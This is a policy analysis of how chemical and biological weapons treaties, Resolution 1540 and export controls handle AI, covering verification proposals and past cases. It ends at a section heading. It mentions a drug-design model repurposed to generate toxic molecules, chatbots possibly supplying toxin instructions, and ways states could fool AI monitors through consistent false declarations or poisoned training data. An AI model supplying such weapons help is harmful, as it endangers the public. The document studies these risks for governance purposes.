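The treaties bind only the states that join them. In 2004 the UN Security Council used its power to bind every UN member, including Egypt and Israel, the two states outside both treaties. Resolution 1540 concerns non-state actors, meaning people and organisations that act without a state's lawful authority. Its main duties are in the first three operative paragraphs:

1. States must not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
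2. States must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, and that also forbid attempts, assistance and financing.
3. States must control "related materials". They have to account for them, protect them physically, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports along with the funds and services connected to them.

The third paragraph is the one that lets officials act before an attack is under way, and its reach depends on how the resolution defines "means of delivery". Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that the resolution seems to leave out dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), because its provisions concern items specifically meant to spread these weapons. That is a fair reading of the definition, which covers only unmanned systems "specially designed for such use". It would include an autonomous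 drone built to spread a nerve agent but not an ordinary crop-spraying drone.

Punzi reads the resolution's third paragraph too narrowly. The resolution defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that "could be used" for these weapons and that are covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or included on a national control list. It therefore covers dual-use technology once that technology is listed. The gap for AI is narrower than Punzi suggests, and a government could close it for its own exporters by adding an entry to its national list.

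### Export controls on goods, software and know-how

Many governments take the chemical and biological entries on their export control lists from the Australia Group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation sorts the group's lists into five categories: precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment categories include related technology and software.

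The group's decisions have no legal force of their own. When the group added items in the past, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had to amend American regulations to carry out the decision. The *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks entries with a letter showing their international origin, which helps an auditor see how many national controls depend on the same source.

Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government should refuse the export of a listed item if it judges that the item is meant for a weapons programme or terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Officials consider the buyer's record, the middlemen, the stated use and the quality of export controls in the receiving country, but they do not have to prove anyone's intent.

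Unlisted items come under a "catch-all" rule. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities have warned it that the item may be for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that already knows this must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The rule can apply to any product, including AI software, but only if someone knows or suspects a link to such weapons.

Leaving an item off the list has another disadvantage. Members have agreed that if one of them refuses to export a listed item, the others will consult it before licensing essentially the same sale to the same buyer. This "no undercut" policy does not apply to catch-all refusals. If a government used the catch-all rule to stop the sale of an AI tool, a company in another member state could therefore supply it without that state having any agreed duty to consult.

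The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) also covers know-how. It defines "technology" as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, in the form of technical data, such as plans and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Sending it abroad by email or explaining it over the telephone can count as an export. But the control applies only to technology directly associated with a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment, and it exempts basic scientific research and anything "in the public domain".

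The rules for software are narrower still, applying only where an entry specifically mentions software. The 2022 biological equipment list has one such entry, which covers software designed for the DNA-making machines on the list. The entry does not cover a model that designs proteins unless its makers designed it for one of those machines.

These instruments set very different standards of proof.

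| Situation | Who judges | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| One BWC member suspects another | Other members or the Security Council | Evidence that the agents have no peaceful justification, with no treaty inspectors to collect it |
| One CWC member suspects another | CWC members, with help from OPCW inspectors | Evidence of purpose, including whether types and quantities fit the stated use |
| A criminal trial | A court | In most legal systems, proof from the prosecution that the accused had a prohibited purpose |
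| Export of a listed item | The licensing office | A judgement that there is a significant risk |
| Export of an unlisted item | The exporter, then the licensing office | Knowledge or an official warning that the item may be for a weapon |

### A new molecule and a computer file

In 2022 the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory and King's College London published a thought experiment that used software meant for designing safe medicines to look for toxic molecules instead. The software generated 40,000 virtual molecules, most previously unidentified, and predicted that some would be more toxic than the nerve agent VX, according to Marc-Michael Blum's chemical weapons section in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025), by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues. The European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly*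 (2024) overstates this prediction by describing all 40,000 as likely more toxic than known warfare agents.

If a chemist makes one of these molecules to poison people, the ban applies even though no Schedule names the chemical. As with chlorine, this is because the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex (OPCW, 2019). But a prosecutor would have to prove the purpose, and a laboratory with a few grams could plausibly call the work drug research.

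The treaty is more useful against large-scale production. In the OPCW text of Article II, a chemical weapons production facility includes equipment designed or used to make any chemical, whether or not it is on a Schedule, that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. But the definition exempts facilities that can make less than a tonne. An unlisted chemical in a small laboratory requires no routine declaration to the OPCW, and under the Australia Group's rules its export needs a licence only if the catch-all applies.

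A design that exists only as a computer file is not an agent, a toxin or a chemical, so possessing it does not in itself breach either treaty. But both treaties ban development, and a state that designs a pathogen for use as a weapon has arguably begun to develop one. The file would be evidence against that state, but its accuser would still have to show that the design was meant for a weapon, because the same file could belong to a vaccine project.

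Sending the file abroad may require a licence if it contains the specific information needed to produce a listed pathogen or toxin. If a new design matches nothing on the list, the licensing duty does not apply, because the technical data are not directly associated with a listed item. The export control is therefore weakest for the most original designs, which are the ones people worry about most when they discuss AI.

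### Published models and advice across borders

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, and a developer who publishes them cannot take them back.

Publishing technology or software also exempts it from most export controls. The Australia Group counts either as in the public domain if it is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", even if it is copyrighted. If governments added a specialised design model to their control lists, its developer would need an export licence to sell it privately to a foreign laboratory but not to publish it worldwide. Some developers attach conditions to the use of their published models, and whether these count as restrictions on dissemination would depend on the terms of the model's licence and on national law.

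The bans on assistance are broader. Under almost any national law based on the CWC, they would cover a developer who gave weights to a group it knew to be making a weapon. But they are hard to apply to a developer who publishes a general model for everyone, because it has no particular recipient in mind and a prosecutor would struggle to show that it meant to help with a weapon or knew it was helping. A court could try to apply Pakistan's phrase "in any way" to reckless publication, but that would be a bold reading.

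In 2018, an Islamic State supporter in Germany made small amounts of ricin using instructions that contacts in Tunisia had sent him through a messaging service. Police arrested him before he could attack anyone. Blum writes that an AI system trained on internet data could in principle have given him similar instructions. If the contacts knew what he was planning, they were accomplices, and Resolution 1540 requires both countries to make such help a crime. If a chatbot had given him the instructions, he would have been just as guilty, but there might have been no accomplice.

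The company that runs the chatbot may still be an exporter, because the Australia Group's definition of technical assistance does not require a human adviser. The company could therefore need a licence to give a user abroad detailed help with a listed toxin. It would probably reply that its model had repeated public information. That defence is strong if the model summarised a textbook, but weaker if it solved a problem particular to the user. It is also unclear under the definition whether advice composed from public sources is itself in the public domain.

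Under the catch-all rule, the outcome depends on what the company knows. Staff who have read an alarming conversation are aware of it, but it is much less clear that a company is "aware" of a conversation only its software has processed. Even a careful reader may not be able to tell what a user wants. Blum's example is a question about spraying crops efficiently, which could come from a farmer or a terrorist. Export law alone does not require a company to look for alarming conversations, though laws written for AI developers may add duties to monitor or report.

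### Research described as defensive

Both treaties allow protective work, since nobody can test a vaccine or a gas mask without some knowledge of the threat. The CWC requires the work to be "directly related" to protection, and under the BWC a state can begin the work without anyone's approval.

In practice, a government that doubts another's explanation has to produce the evidence itself, though under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) it can at least request an inspection.

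AI makes it harder to tell defensive work from offensive work. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) point out in *Redefining Biological Weapons* that the tools for defending against an AI-designed pathogen are the same ones that could create it. The amount of material in a laboratory is often a clue to its purpose, but a computer model has no comparable quantity. An outsider who learned that a defence ministry had designed a thousand toxins on a computer could not easily tell whether that was more than defence required. The European Leadership Network wants states to be as open as possible about their experiments with AI in biodefence, because others may easily mistake them for offensive work. This is sensible, although a state with a real weapons programme could publish a selective account.

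Riot control and medicine, like protection, are permitted purposes that could serve as cover. The CWC defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends, and it allows police to use such agents. Blum thinks states may become more interested in irritants and incapacitating chemicals than in highly lethal ones, and that they could use AI to develop them under the label of riot control or medicine. Inspectors would then find an unscheduled chemical for which the government had a lawful explanation.

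### Whether the treaties already cover AI

People who think the treaties are sufficient rely on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Both treaties ban weapons by their purpose, whatever the agent and however someone made it.
2. AI is one more way to design or make an agent.
3. Making a chemical or biological weapon with AI is therefore already illegal.
4. States should apply the existing law better and do not need new law.

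The European Leadership Network accepts the first three steps and calls the prohibitions "all-encompassing", whether or not AI is involved. Blum likewise writes that the general-purpose criterion will cover new chemicals. They are right about this, and a government could not defend its weapon as lawful on the grounds that a computer had designed it.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three, and neither source accepts it without qualification. The law also imposes duties on people with no hostile purpose, such as exporters who must apply for a licence. The European Leadership Network says that AI, as an intangible technology, spreads easily and will be hard to contain with export controls.

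The argument on the other side concerns these earlier duties:

1. Officials seldom know a person's purpose in advance, so they depend on lists of things they can check.
2. The lists do not cover general AI models or most design files.
3. The companies that supply AI usually cannot see what a user intends, so the catch-all and the bans on assistance rarely apply.
4. Someone can therefore do part of the work towards a weapon without meeting any legal duty that would alert the authorities.

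The first premise is true of routine checks but leaves out intelligence, which often prompts a government to use the catch-all. The second is largely right for the Australia Group's lists, with exceptions for software tied to listed machines and data about listed agents. The third is right for published models but less certain for a company that runs its own service and keeps records, because the company can find out more if it chooses to or if a law requires it.

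The conclusion holds for "part of the work". According to VCDNP, weapons programmes have traditionally relied on physical materials, equipment and specialised facilities, and current developments are an evolution and not yet a revolution. Someone with a design still has to buy materials and equipment, and sellers and customs officers may notice. AI removes some of the early warning, and more of it if the person no longer needs the suppliers or colleagues who might have raised the alarm.

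The two arguments are compatible, since one is about what is forbidden and the other about what triggers a check. Punzi and Blum disagree over the remedy. Punzi wants the Security Council to extend Resolution 1540 explicitly to AI. Blum expects the political climate to stall any substantial revision, and quotes a former US coordinator for the resolution as saying that its committee had been reluctant even to discuss controls on new technologies. A new resolution looks like the slowest available route, given how much the existing definition leaves to national lists. Roul and Kiyaei, in *NGO Statement*, asked for "proactive measures" under the CWC and through the OPCW, which would at least avoid negotiating a new instrument.

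### Whether to widen the biological treaty's definition

Borkar, Kumar and Connors make a more ambitious proposal in a paper for a competition sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They argue that the BWC's implicit focus on disease in people, animals and plants makes it unclear whether the treaty covers two threats.

One threat is that engineered microbes could be used to damage materials such as steel and concrete. Bacteria already corrode pipes and sewers, and because these microbes do not harm people or farming, they are generally absent from lists of controlled pathogens. The other threat is a cyberattack on biological production. A hacker might secretly alter an order at a DNA company so that its machines made something harmful, or might shut down a vaccine plant. In 2017, the NotPetya malware halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck and caused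 more than $1.3 billion in damage.

The proposal would extend the definition of a biological agent to anything biological that may harm "inanimate entities", including materials and information infrastructure that society depends on. It would also extend the definition of a weapon to digital systems and computer code designed to enable the production or use of such agents, or to disrupt the supply of a critical biological product, for hostile purposes.

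The case for the first change is fairly good. Article I does not say that an agent must cause disease, so a lawyer could argue that it already covers a microbe bred to damage an enemy's bridges. But when BWC members restated the treaty's scope in 2006, they referred to agents that affect humans, animals or plants, and a state accused of sabotage could quote that phrase in its defence. A short statement that damage to materials also counts would remove that defence.

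The second change is harder to defend. If a hacked machine produces a toxin for a hostile purpose, the treaty already covers the toxin, whatever its "method of production". A cyberattack that shuts down a vaccine plant may lead to deaths, but it involves no biological agent. Under the new definition, a ransomware gang that carried out such an attack could count as a user of biological weapons. Members would then have to decide whether the BWC had been breached each time criminals hacked a drug company. Adding code to the definition could also suggest that the treaty had not previously covered hostile computer-aided design, which would help any state accused of past work of this kind.

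The wording would also do little about general-purpose AI, because it covers only code "designed to" enable production or use for hostile purposes. Chatbots and published protein models are not designed for this, so the companies that make them would have no new duties.

Reopening the BWC also carries a procedural risk. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of members have accepted it, and only for those that have, so some states could be under the old definition and others under the new one for years. The proposal would avoid this by having members affirm a wider understanding at a review conference or a special meeting. That is the better route, but such meetings normally work by consensus, and members have not agreed on a verification system since talks collapsed in 2001. A statement about materials might pass, but a package that also redefined cyberattacks would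 give every reluctant government something to object to.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The Australia Group has discussed AI since at least June 2024, when its chair listed it among the technologies that members had considered. In January 2025, Blum found no mention of AI in the group's control lists. After the June 2026 meeting in Paris, the Australia Group (2026) reported that participants had discussed AI again and "noted both its benefits and risks". Participants also discussed controls on intangible transfers of technology and updated the control lists. The chair did not say what had changed in the lists and announced no control on AI models or biological data.

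Blum suggested that the European Union and its members explore adding AI software of particular relevance to chemical weapons to the Australia Group's control lists, with help from a temporary working group that included AI practitioners. The Australia Group's published criteria for new entries include whether a control would be reasonably practical to enforce. That might be the case for a specialised program that a company sells to known customers, but almost certainly not for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

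The group's members are 42 countries and the European Union. Albania and Montenegro have recently promised to follow its rules without joining, and other governments copy its lists. But China and Russia are not members, which limits what a new entry could achieve. An entry for AI software would not bind Chinese developers unless China chose to adopt it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and a wider range of dual-use technology, includes Russia. But it decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's lists.

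In January 2025 the US Commerce Department unilaterally introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful AI models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

American controls on biological data have been indirect. In January 2025, the Commerce Department restricted exports of some advanced laboratory instruments, partly because they can generate data suitable for training biological design tools. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited transfers of Americans' genetic data in bulk to China, Russia and several other countries. The rule does not cover data about pathogens, which matter more for designing a weapon.

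In early 2025, Blum advised the European Union to prepare rules for AI and chemical weapons but wait before enacting them. He argued that there were no real cases to learn from, that early rules might be weak or damage useful research, and that governments find it hard to change existing regulations. He also wanted officials to decide in advance which developments would end the wait. His case for patience depends on that step, because without agreed triggers it is hard to distinguish a government that is waiting for better evidence from one that has no plan.

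## How well the institutions carry out their tasks

Under the laws against chemical and biological weapons, governments report on laboratories, chemical plants, trade and legislation, and officials in Geneva, New York and The Hague count the reports. These records are the best evidence of whether institutions do their routine work, but much weaker evidence about hidden weapons. For example, the Soviet Union took part in the first exchange of yearly reports under the BWC, in 1987, while it was running a secret weapons programme.

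### Who sends in reports

Governments submit yearly reports under the BWC, known as confidence-building measures, and report separately to a Security Council committee on how they carry out Resolution 1540. Smith and colleagues compiled the figures below, which run to mid-2025 for the BWC and to 2022 for Resolution 1540.

| Record | States | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BWC report every year since 2020 | 60 of 189 | 32% |
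| BWC report in some years since 2020 | 76 of 189 | 40% |
| BWC report before 2020 but not since | 18 of 189 | 10% |
| No BWC report ever | 35 of 189 | 19% |
| First report under Resolution 1540 | 185 of 193 | 96% |
| Further information under Resolution 1540 | 124 of 193 | 64% |
| National action plan under Resolution 1540 | 38 of 193 | 20% |

BWC reporting has improved. The article *BWC confidence building measures* notes that no more than half of the members submitted a report in any year before 2021. According to CBW Events, Daniel Feakes, who runs the BWC's support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the trend was positive, especially among states reporting for the first time.

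These figures measure coverage, not whether the answers are complete. A state that reports every year probably has an official who knows where the main laboratories are and can get answers from several ministries, which is useful in itself. But no one has the job of checking that the answers are complete, because the BWC has no formal capacity to compile or summarise what states send in. Outsiders can check only some of the reports, since the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page gives public access to a report only if the state consents. According to a United Nations transcript, members last changed the forms in 2011, and then only slightly, so the forms predate today's AI models by a decade.

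The 96 per cent figure for Resolution 1540 overstates how well states report. A state must submit one initial report and after that provides updates when it sees fit or when the committee asks, so a government that filed in 2004 and never reported again still counts towards the 96 per cent.

There are two explanations for the missing reports. Smith and colleagues say that analyses of both systems consistently attribute them to small staffs, administrative burden and turnover more than to political resistance. *BWC confidence building measures* adds that members disagree about whether they have to report, because the reports are only "politically binding", and that this probably keeps numbers down. Both explanations may be true, although a state with something to hide would also claim to be short of staff. AI software can reduce officials' workload, but it cannot persuade a government that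 it has an obligation to report.

Counts of national laws have the same limits. By the OPCW's own count, around 2020 about three-fifths of CWC members had laws covering all the basic requirements, and about a fifth had reported none. No BWC body keeps an equivalent tally, although the yearly reports include a form on legislation and the 1540 committee keeps a table of legal provisions for each state. Such tallies show which countries have laws under which a weapon-maker could be charged, but not whether the police would notice one.

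### Staff, money and inspections

The BWC's Implementation Support Unit began work with three posts after the 2006 review conference, and the 2022 conference added a fourth. The unit collects the yearly reports, prepares meetings and advises governments. It submits its own annual report to the yearly meeting of BWC members, which also handles budgets, according to UNIDIR and the record of the December 2025 BWC Meeting of States Parties. The yearly meeting could not hold substantive discussions in 2023 or 2024, according to CBW Events.

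In the early 2020s, the OPCW had roughly 500 staff and a budget of around €80 million a year. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it carried out 241 inspections of industrial sites a year. Several thousand sites were open to inspection, and it visited plants handling the most dangerous chemicals more often.

The number of inspections is better evidence than the number of reports, because inspectors visit the sites themselves. But the count covers only declared sites. If inspectors find nothing wrong year after year, companies may be obeying the rules, or an offender may be working at an undeclared site. To address this, the CWC lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Some diplomats would say the threat of one was enough to deter violations, but there is no way to tell from the record.

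Destroying every declared chemical weapon does not mean that none remain, as Syria shows. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the world's last declared stockpile. In October 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office welcomed the destruction that August of 42 munitions from the fallen Assad government's programme, and said that much work on the programme's remnants was still to be done.

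That work also depends on money from outside the OPCW's regular budget. Britain gave £3.5 million through the OPCW's Syria trust fund after Assad fell. Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A loss of that kind would not appear in the regular budget.

### Negotiating a way to check the biological treaty

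The BWC has no inspectors, and its members spent most of the 1990s trying to add them. An Ad Hoc Group negotiated a protocol from 1995, and by 2001 its chair had a full draft. The draft would have required governments to declare relevant facilities and set up a new organisation to visit some of them and investigate suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies at risk.

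Since the group worked by consensus, that was enough to stop it. Guthrie, in a CBW Events report from Geneva, points out that without the consensus rule the group could have carried on, as some delegates wanted. But it is unclear whether a protocol would have been worth much without the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

Formal work on verification resumed only after the 2022 review conference, which set up a Working Group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the group's mandate "to strengthen the effectiveness and to improve the implementation" of the treaty. The group has seven topics, including verification, yearly reports and national laws. It is also meant to recommend how to create two standing bodies, one to review science and technology and one to organise assistance to poorer members.

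Members did not adopt that draft report in December 2025. They added a session in February 2026 and met again in August. According to CBW Events, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of that session, either formally or in informal talks.

The percentage can mislead because it is based on word count, and the remaining disputes are the old, difficult ones: trade restrictions, the role of consensus in the new bodies, what the annual meeting would have the power to decide, and whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding. Every agreed paragraph is also provisional, so if the whole text fails, no state has to stand by any of it. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States queried the phrase "legally-binding" and opposed letting donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union, pay into an assistance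 fund.

UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* page lists the tenth session, the last before the group's mandate expires, for 7–11 December 2026. The annual meeting on 14–16 December was then due to choose dates for the next review conference, in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic, but that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to wonder privately whether another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol, would suit the work better.

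Complete success in December would give the BWC a source of scientific advice, an assistance body and another working group to continue discussing verification, but it would not create inspectors. The chair hoped the 2027 conference could put some decisions into effect at once, because otherwise they might have to wait until the next one, in 2032.

### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW began looking at AI early. Its Scientific Advisory Board discussed the subject at a workshop in 2017, covered it in part of a chapter-length review in 2018, and recommended in 2023 that the organisation monitor AI's risks and opportunities. The secretariat then held a meeting of outside experts in April 2024 and the Rabat conference that October, which had 190 participants from 46 member states.

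A temporary working group of 15 experts followed, with a mandate for the whole of 2025 and funding from the European Union and the United States. It published its report in March 2026. Its plan for digitising declarations is one of 16 recommendations. The others, as OPCW lists them, include these:

- review inspection practice for tasks where pattern recognition, satellite images or other open sources could help;
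- develop and validate models that help identify chemicals from laboratory and sensor data;
- build a secure chatbot for staff, so that inspectors can look up equipment and industrial processes;
- draw up indicators that help national authorities recognise misuse of AI;
- hire data scientists and software engineers;
- pair countries that have advanced AI capabilities with countries that do not.

Hiring specialists is probably the recommendation to start with. Without them, the secretariat cannot judge a supplier's claims, and the working group says the organisation needs them to be an informed user and evaluator. Most of the recommendations would strengthen the OPCW's existing work, and only a few, such as those on indicators and contacts with software vendors, deal with AI as a threat.

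Members' first response, at the Executive Council in March 2026, was cautious. The European Union (2026) welcomed the report, asked for continuous expert monitoring of AI and offered further voluntary contributions for work on emerging technologies. It was also waiting for the final report of a separate OPCW research competition on AI. India (2026) only took note of the recommendations and wanted members to consult first on data security, human oversight, cost and the effect on the secretariat's structure and priorities.

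India's question about cost is fair, because members had adopted the programme and budget for 2026–2027 in November 2025 (OPCW, 2025), four months before the report came out. Larger projects therefore had to rely on voluntary contributions or on changes to the 2027 budget, which TASS reported were on the agenda of the members' conference in November 2026. Britain told the same conference that AI offered opportunities for verification but could also change "the nature and prevalence of the threat" (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero). A month earlier it had named the 2028 CWC review conference as one route for updating verification, which would put some of the larger changes years away.

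### What AI already does and what people propose

Smith and colleagues examined where AI is used in the tasks that support the ban on biological weapons. It is used for some laboratory and export work, mostly in neighbouring fields. They found no use of it so far in reporting under the BWC or Resolution 1540.

Laboratories increasingly keep their records in software that logs stocks of biological material, supplies used, equipment readings and who entered which room. An AI model can learn what is normal for one laboratory and flag departures from it, such as samples leaving the freezer more often than usual. Drug manufacturers already use AI to spot failing equipment and deviations in production. Several vendors of laboratory software advertise similar functions, but Smith and colleagues rightly treat the advertising as a sign of how the products are developing, not as evidence of how many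 laboratories use them. Using such flags to decide where a regulator sends its inspectors is still a proposal, and it would help least in laboratories that keep paper notebooks.

To classify a product for export, an exporter has to work out whether it matches an entry on a control list. Giving a chatbot the list and a description of the product frequently produces wrong answers, because language models fail to resolve the layers of conditions and exceptions in the entries. An exporter who relies on a wrong answer may waste a few weeks on an unnecessary licence, or may sell a controlled item without the licensing office ever hearing of it.

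Some companies and research institutes use a more modest tool. The engineer or researcher answers a series of questions, and the tool makes a first assessment and sends doubtful cases to a compliance officer. This also leaves a record of who decided what. Among governments, a South Korean institute has used a system to help classify large numbers of nuclear items for reactor exports. Australia's defence department runs a public assistant that answers questions about the country's export law, with a warning that the answers may be wrong, and the US State Department has a similar service for arms exporters. These examples show that licensing offices can put such tools into service, but they are not evidence that AI has caught a buyer for a biological or chemical weapons programme. A similar tool trained on past applications could also point out that an export qualifies for a simplified licence,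 or that a document resembles earlier forgeries, but both uses are still only proposals.

For the yearly BWC reports, the proposal is to use AI for largely clerical work. A language model on a government's own computers would pull facts from scattered files, compare this year's draft with last year's, and flag problems such as a laboratory missing from the new draft or a law cited under the wrong title. An official would then check the result. Customs and financial authorities already use AI for the same underlying tasks, so there is little reason to doubt that it could work. It would be most useful when the one person who understood the forms has moved to another post.

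In the audit's terms, the same software could strengthen reporting but slightly weaken detection, which the proposal does not address. Inconsistencies in a report are among the few clues available to outsiders, and a government that uses AI to clean up its drafts removes any revealing errors along with the careless ones. The software is probably still worth using, since outsiders also get no clues when a government submits no report.

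Using AI to verify the BWC itself is the least developed idea and has had the most political attention. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an "AI verification system that everyone can trust". In theory such a system would search scientific papers, satellite images, genetic databases and the yearly reports for signs of a weapons programme. Smith and colleagues find that the idea has not gone beyond exploratory discussion, and their reasons are convincing. Much of the data is incomplete, and peaceful and hostile research often look the same. The BWC also has no body to receive the system's findings, hear the accused state's answer and decide what to do. The IAEA can use AI in nuclear safeguards because it already has inspectors, agreed procedures and a legal right to ask questions. AI would make such an organisation faster, but the BWC's members would still have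 to agree to set one up, which they failed to do in 2001.

### Objections to using AI for oversight

False alarms are the most basic problem. When violations are rare, most alerts will be mistakes even if the system is good. In an invented example, a regulator has 10,000 laboratory records, of which 10 reflect real wrongdoing. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the innocent records will produce about 209 alerts, 200 of them false.

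Supporters reply that an alert is only a reason for a person to look. This argument is reasonable when checking is easy. A regulator can call a laboratory about a missing entry, and the OPCW can ask two governments why one country's declared exports of a chemical do not match the other's declared imports. The working group gives those trade mismatches as an example of what its system would find more easily. The argument is much weaker for the BWC, where an alert about a foreign laboratory could become a public accusation before anyone had checked it.

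Confidential data is hard to handle because the most useful records are the ones that states and companies least want to share. The OPCW may not publish how much of each chemical an individual country produces. The working group considers that the systems it proposes would count as "high-risk" under rules such as the European Union's AI Act. It therefore proposes to run them on computers with no connection to outside networks, restrict access, log every change to a record and leave decisions to staff. This addresses the risk of a commercial AI company holding state secrets, but it also means that the OPCW cannot rent the newest model over the internet and will need money and people to run its own. Isolating the computers also does not protect the data from a dishonest employee.

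The shared ledgers that Smith and colleagues examine store only a digital fingerprint of each document and the time it was filed, not its contents. This is enough to reveal tampering, but it cannot show whether a report was true when filed, and even a list of dates and senders may be sensitive. A well-designed ledger may also fail to attract users. IBM and the shipping company Maersk closed their ledger for trade documents because too few firms joined.

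Poorer countries have reason to worry that AI tools will mainly help governments that already manage well, because rich states have the computers, the clean data and the specialists. At the Geneva talks in August 2026, some delegations had one person to follow several simultaneous meetings, and such states are poorly placed to install and supervise an AI system. The OPCW (2025) acknowledges in a note on the Rabat conference that the benefits have to reach all regions. The pairing scheme at the OPCW and assistance under Article X of the BWC are both sensible ways to spread them. India promotes another, a voluntary collection of shared AI resources that several CWC members have endorsed. All of these depend on donors. If a donor pays for a reporting tool, a fair test would be whether the 35 states that have never filed a BWC report begin to do so, rather than how much time it saves the 60 that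 file every year.

A state that knows what an AI system looks for can try to evade it by keeping false declarations consistent from year to year or by corrupting the system's training data. One national licensing official told Smith and colleagues that, because of such manipulation, these tools might have to stay inside government. Secrecy could guard against this, but it conflicts with one of the working group's principles, that the OPCW should keep member states fully informed about how it uses AI. States also will not trust a system that is used to accuse them without explanation.

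The OPCW could reasonably tell members what data it uses and who reviews the results while keeping the exact triggers secret, much as a tax office does. A stronger defence is to check a state's declarations against sources the state does not control, such as its trading partners' declarations, satellite images and inspectors' own samples.

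## Past weapons programmes, attacks and investigations

Past programmes and attacks are better evidence of how governance copes with people determined to break the rules than counts of reports and inspections, which describe its routine operation. For each of the five cases below, an auditor would want to know who could have noticed, what they saw, and which control was missing or ignored.

### The Soviet programme

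In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The leak exposed part of a weapons programme that had kept growing after the Soviet Union signed the BWC, as *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons* recounts.

Local doctors saw the outbreak first. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records, but two pathologists kept their own notes and tissue samples. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, it was also told that meat was the cause, which several respected American scientists found plausible. The BWC gave nobody the right to visit the city, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any inquiry by the Security Council.

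In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described a network of laboratories hidden inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier thought the contaminated-meat explanation plausible, then led a team that interviewed families and mapped the victims' movements. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on the same day. Doctors, spies and scientists had each held part of the evidence for years, but no institution had the authority to demand the rest.

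### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group with trained scientists among its members, released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The first attack killed eight people and the second at least 13.

After Matsumoto, police suspected a local man who had called for an ambulance and whose wife was among the victims. That summer, people living near the group's compound complained of fumes. Forensic scientists later found traces of sarin in the soil there, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. But police were wary of acting against a registered religion, and several regional forces held separate pieces of the evidence. Police planned a raid for 22 March. The group expected the raid and attacked the subway two days earlier.

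The CWC had not yet taken effect, and Japan had no specific law against making sarin until parliament passed one that April. The group bought its chemicals through front companies, and nobody was responsible for adding up their purchases. Today's laws would probably have made more difference here than in any of the other cases, because police could have investigated the manufacture of sarin before anyone died.

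### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. A Florida doctor suspected anthrax in the first patient diagnosed, and a state laboratory that had prepared for such an event confirmed it within days. Health officials gave Senate staff antibiotics promptly after one letter was opened at the Senate, but employees at the mail centre that had handled the letter waited about a week, and two of them died.

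The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong scientist, who later received a settlement from the government. In 2008 it concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax had come from, so the case against Ivins also rests on circumstantial evidence that no court has tested.

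If the FBI was right, staff vetting failed, and export controls and checks on purchases were irrelevant because the attacker already had the training, the material and permission to use it. An expert panel later concluded that the Army should have denied Ivins a security clearance because of his psychiatric history. American law at the time also regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens between laboratories but did not require every laboratory that held them to register. Congress added that requirement in 2002.

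### Syria after it joined the CWC

Syria joined the CWC in the autumn of 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed and destroyed. OPCW staff kept finding omissions in the declaration, and from 2014 investigators confirmed further attacks, many with chlorine. Destroying the declared stockpile could not remove the threat of chlorine attacks, since chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical.

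In Syria, inspectors reported the chemical attacks while they were still going on, but governments did not agree on a response. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect the Assad government. CWC members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021, seven years after the first findings on chlorine.

### Salisbury and the change to the Schedules

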